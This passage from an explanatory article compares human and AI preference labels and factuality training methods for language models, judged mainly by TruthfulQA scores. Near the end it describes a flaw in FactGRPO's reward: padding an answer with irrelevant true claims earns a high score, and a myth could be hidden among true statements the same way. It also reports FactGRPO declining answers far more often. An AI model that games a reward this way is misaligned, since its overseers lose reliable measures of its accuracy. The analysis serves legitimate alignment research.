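None of the 14 datasets changed the model's score on a broad test of academic knowledge by more than about a point, so the gains on TruthfulQA are unlikely to come from new facts. It is more likely that training changed which of the claims it had already learned the model expressed, or how readily it contradicted a question's premise.

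Llama 2 Chat 13B, which Meta built on the same underlying model as Tülu 2 and trained with human preference labels, scored 88.0% on the same test. The best Tülu 2 model trained on GPT-4's labels scored 72.3%. Meta's data and methods differed in many other ways, so the gap isn't evidence that people label myths better than GPT-4, but it does rule out simply ranking AI labels above human ones.

### Why studies of human labels disagree

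Two other studies trained models on Anthropic's human labels and reported opposite effects on TruthfulQA scores. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that RLHF significantly improved multiple-choice scores, though the researchers did not expect RLHF to be the best route to honesty. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four small open models on about 100,000 comparison pairs of the same kind, and the models' accuracy fell by 25% on average.

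Most of that fall came when Li and colleagues first trained each model to imitate the answers that crowdworkers had chosen, before it learned from any comparison. An early language model had written those answers. A crowdworker who picks the better of two poor answers has labeled the pair correctly, but a model trained to imitate that answer still learns from a poor one. Tülu 2 had already learned to follow instructions from other data, and Ivison and colleagues trained it only on the comparisons, which may be why the same source of labels raised its score.

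Training on AI-generated preferences also gives mixed results. *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023) reports that a model scored higher on truthfulness but lower on honesty after reinforcement learning than before it. Both scores are meant to measure something close to telling the truth, so either one alone is a weak basis for choosing a labeler.

### Preferred answers with more mistakes

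People can prefer a model's answers even as those answers become less reliable. In *HRLAIF*, researchers at Tencent had ChatGPT label answers to 18,500 prompts in Chinese and English, and used the labels to train a model with 13 billion parameters. Human evaluators compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on 240 new prompts. They also marked whether each answer was satisfactory on its own, which required it to be honest, harmless and helpful.

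After basic RLAIF, the model won 58.1% of the comparisons, but its share of satisfactory answers fell from 62.9% to 58.3%, a difference of 11 answers out of 240. A difference that small could be due to chance, but this is less likely because the model's average on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming also fell, from 47.3 to 39.4.

The evaluators' preference came mostly from longer, better-presented answers. In one example, a user asked for the line that follows a famous phrase in an ancient Chinese poem. The starting model quoted the poem. The RLAIF model added an inaccurate explanation of the poem, and the evaluators marked that answer unsatisfactory. Training that rewards detail gives a model more opportunities to make false claims, whether or not the labeler accepts any of them as true.

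ChatGPT was a weak labeler for questions with definite answers. Its labels matched human evaluators' on 78% of open questions, excluding ties, but on only 56% of mathematics problems and 48% of multiple-choice questions. The hybrid method gave ChatGPT the reference answers for the mathematics and multiple-choice questions. It first sorted the responses into right and wrong, then compared the reasoning only among the right ones. The researchers left pairs of wrong answers tied. Agreement rose to 80% on mathematics and 82% on multiple choice.

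With these labels and some extra training on harmful prompts, the model's share of satisfactory answers rose to 65.0%, and it still won 56.9% of comparisons with the starting model. Its benchmark average stayed at 47.3 at the point where basic RLAIF's had fallen to 39.4. The improvement came from answer keys rather than a return to human labelers, and it cost only about 10% more per prompt than basic AI labeling.

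The results give little reason to think that basic RLAIF taught the model myths. On the 20 open questions, 19 answers were satisfactory both before and after training, and on the 20 knowledge questions the number rose from nine to ten. The model did worse after training on tasks such as classifying, extracting and summarizing text. The experiment didn't include a model trained on human labels, so it can't show whether crowdworkers would have done better.

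### Labels or a stronger model's answers

In training with AI feedback, a strong model can both write the example answers that the new model first imitates and supply the labels. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) separates the effects of the two. The researchers trained several families of open models using prompts from ShareGPT, a popular dataset whose example answers come from GPT-3.5.

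In the usual pipeline, the models imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts and then learned from GPT-4's labels on the other 90%. Compared with imitating GPT-3.5 alone, this raised the win rate on a standard test by more than ten percentage points for nearly every model. But models that instead imitated GPT-4's own answers to all the prompts, without any labels, did as well as the ones trained on labels, or better. When the models had already imitated GPT-4's answers in the first step, adding GPT-4's labels made little difference.

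By this measure, almost none of the gain depended on the labels. GPT-4's labels mainly made up for the weaker examples from GPT-3.5. The same pattern appeared when Claude wrote the answers and supplied the labels. The experiment also favored the labels, because the model that supplied them judged the final test.

The test compared answers to 805 general instructions and did not measure truthfulness, so labels could still matter more for myths. Even so, if a developer switches to an AI labeler and the trained model now rejects the 10% claim, the model may have copied the correction from example answers rather than learned it from the labels. It can also pick up a myth from the example answers before any labeler sees it.

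The researchers warn against applying their result to human feedback. People usually find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, so human labels may be worth collecting even when AI labels add little to AI-written examples.

### Factuality training that lowered TruthfulQA scores

Developers can reward factual accuracy directly if general preference labels do little to improve it. In October 2026, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues) tested five such methods separately on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. GPT-4o marked the answers to all 817 TruthfulQA questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Two of the methods sharply lowered the share of correct answers.

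The "examples only" column gives the score after a method's first step, in which the model imitates example answers and receives no reward. FactAlign has no separate step of this kind. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the shares of correct and declined answers.

| Method | Correct, examples only | Correct, full method | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 41.6% | 10.8% | 47.6% |
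| FLAME | 43.1% | 42.4% | 10.8% | 46.8% |
| FactAlign | – | 43.5% | 11.1% | 45.4% |
| KnowRL | 40.1% | 40.3% | 12.4% | 47.3% |
| FactGRPO | 23.6% | 23.1% | 36.8% | 40.1% |
| FAITH | 16.5% | 17.0% | 2.9% | 80.1% |

Both drops happened before the models received any reward, so an AI-graded reward did not cause them. Reward training then lowered FactGRPO's score by half a point and raised FAITH's by half a point. For FactGRPO, it corrected 38 wrong answers and made 42 right answers wrong.

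FAITH's examples were a problem because they were short reference answers from quiz datasets. After imitating them, the model wrote biographies that averaged three words, down from 274. TruthfulQA's questions are hard to answer correctly in so few words. For example, a model that has learned to answer in short phrases can more easily answer the question about smashing a mirror with "bad luck" than explain that nothing in particular will happen.

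FactGRPO's lower score is misleading in a different way. The model gave fewer wrong answers than the starting model, 40.1% compared with 47.6%, but declined to answer more than three times as often. Under TruthfulQA's original rule, which counts declining as truthful, FactGRPO's score would rise from 52% to 60%, while FAITH's would still fall, to 20%. For a developer who mainly wants a model to stop repeating myths, FactGRPO's result is arguably an improvement, though users get fewer answers.

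Longer reward training could still do harm. Amatya and colleagues trained each model only once, and gave FactGRPO about a tenth of the training steps in its original paper. They also found a flaw in FactGRPO's reward, which relies on a claim-by-claim web check, much like SAFE. The reward grows with the number of supported claims, even if they are irrelevant. One answer consisted of a disclaimer that the model had no information about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, followed by facts about garden design and other designers. It scored 0.93 out of 1 for factuality. A model could get a high reward in the same way by surrounding a myth with true statements about the brain.

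The researchers also repeated FLAME's original experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model. When the model judged its own answers for overall quality, training on those preferences lowered the share of supported facts in 183 biographies from 53.9% to 51.6%. When a fact-checker ranked the answers to factual prompts instead, the share hardly changed, from 54.6% to 54.2%. Biographies contain few common myths, but the difference suggests that an AI labeler should judge accuracy separately from general quality.

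### Combining human and AI labels

Many developers now use both crowdworkers and AI labelers. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) describes growing use of AI preferences, partly because people struggle to evaluate models that outperform them, and covers several methods that combine human and AI feedback. AI models now make some of the judgments about truthfulness, as in the Tülu 3 mixture, but companies still buy human labels.

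Adding human labels to AI labels doesn't automatically help. Lee and colleagues found that combining the two was no better than using human labels alone, though they tested only a few ways of combining them. For common myths, the result depends on how the developer handles disagreements between the human and AI labelers. An expert with a reliable source could correct errors in the disputed pairs, but treating the human choice as correct could reintroduce errors that the AI labeler had avoided.

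Some research on AI labels uses the second approach. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) considers a small set of human labels alongside a larger set of AI labels, and defines bias as any difference between the AI labeler's probability of choosing an answer and people's. That definition is reasonable for tone or style, but it can also count an AI labeler's greater accuracy as bias. Suppose 60% of people choose the answer that repeats the 10% claim. An AI labeler that also chose it 60% of the time would count as unbiased, while one that chose it 2% of the time would have a bias of 58 percentage points. Fully correcting that bias would raise the myth's share of the labels back to 60%.
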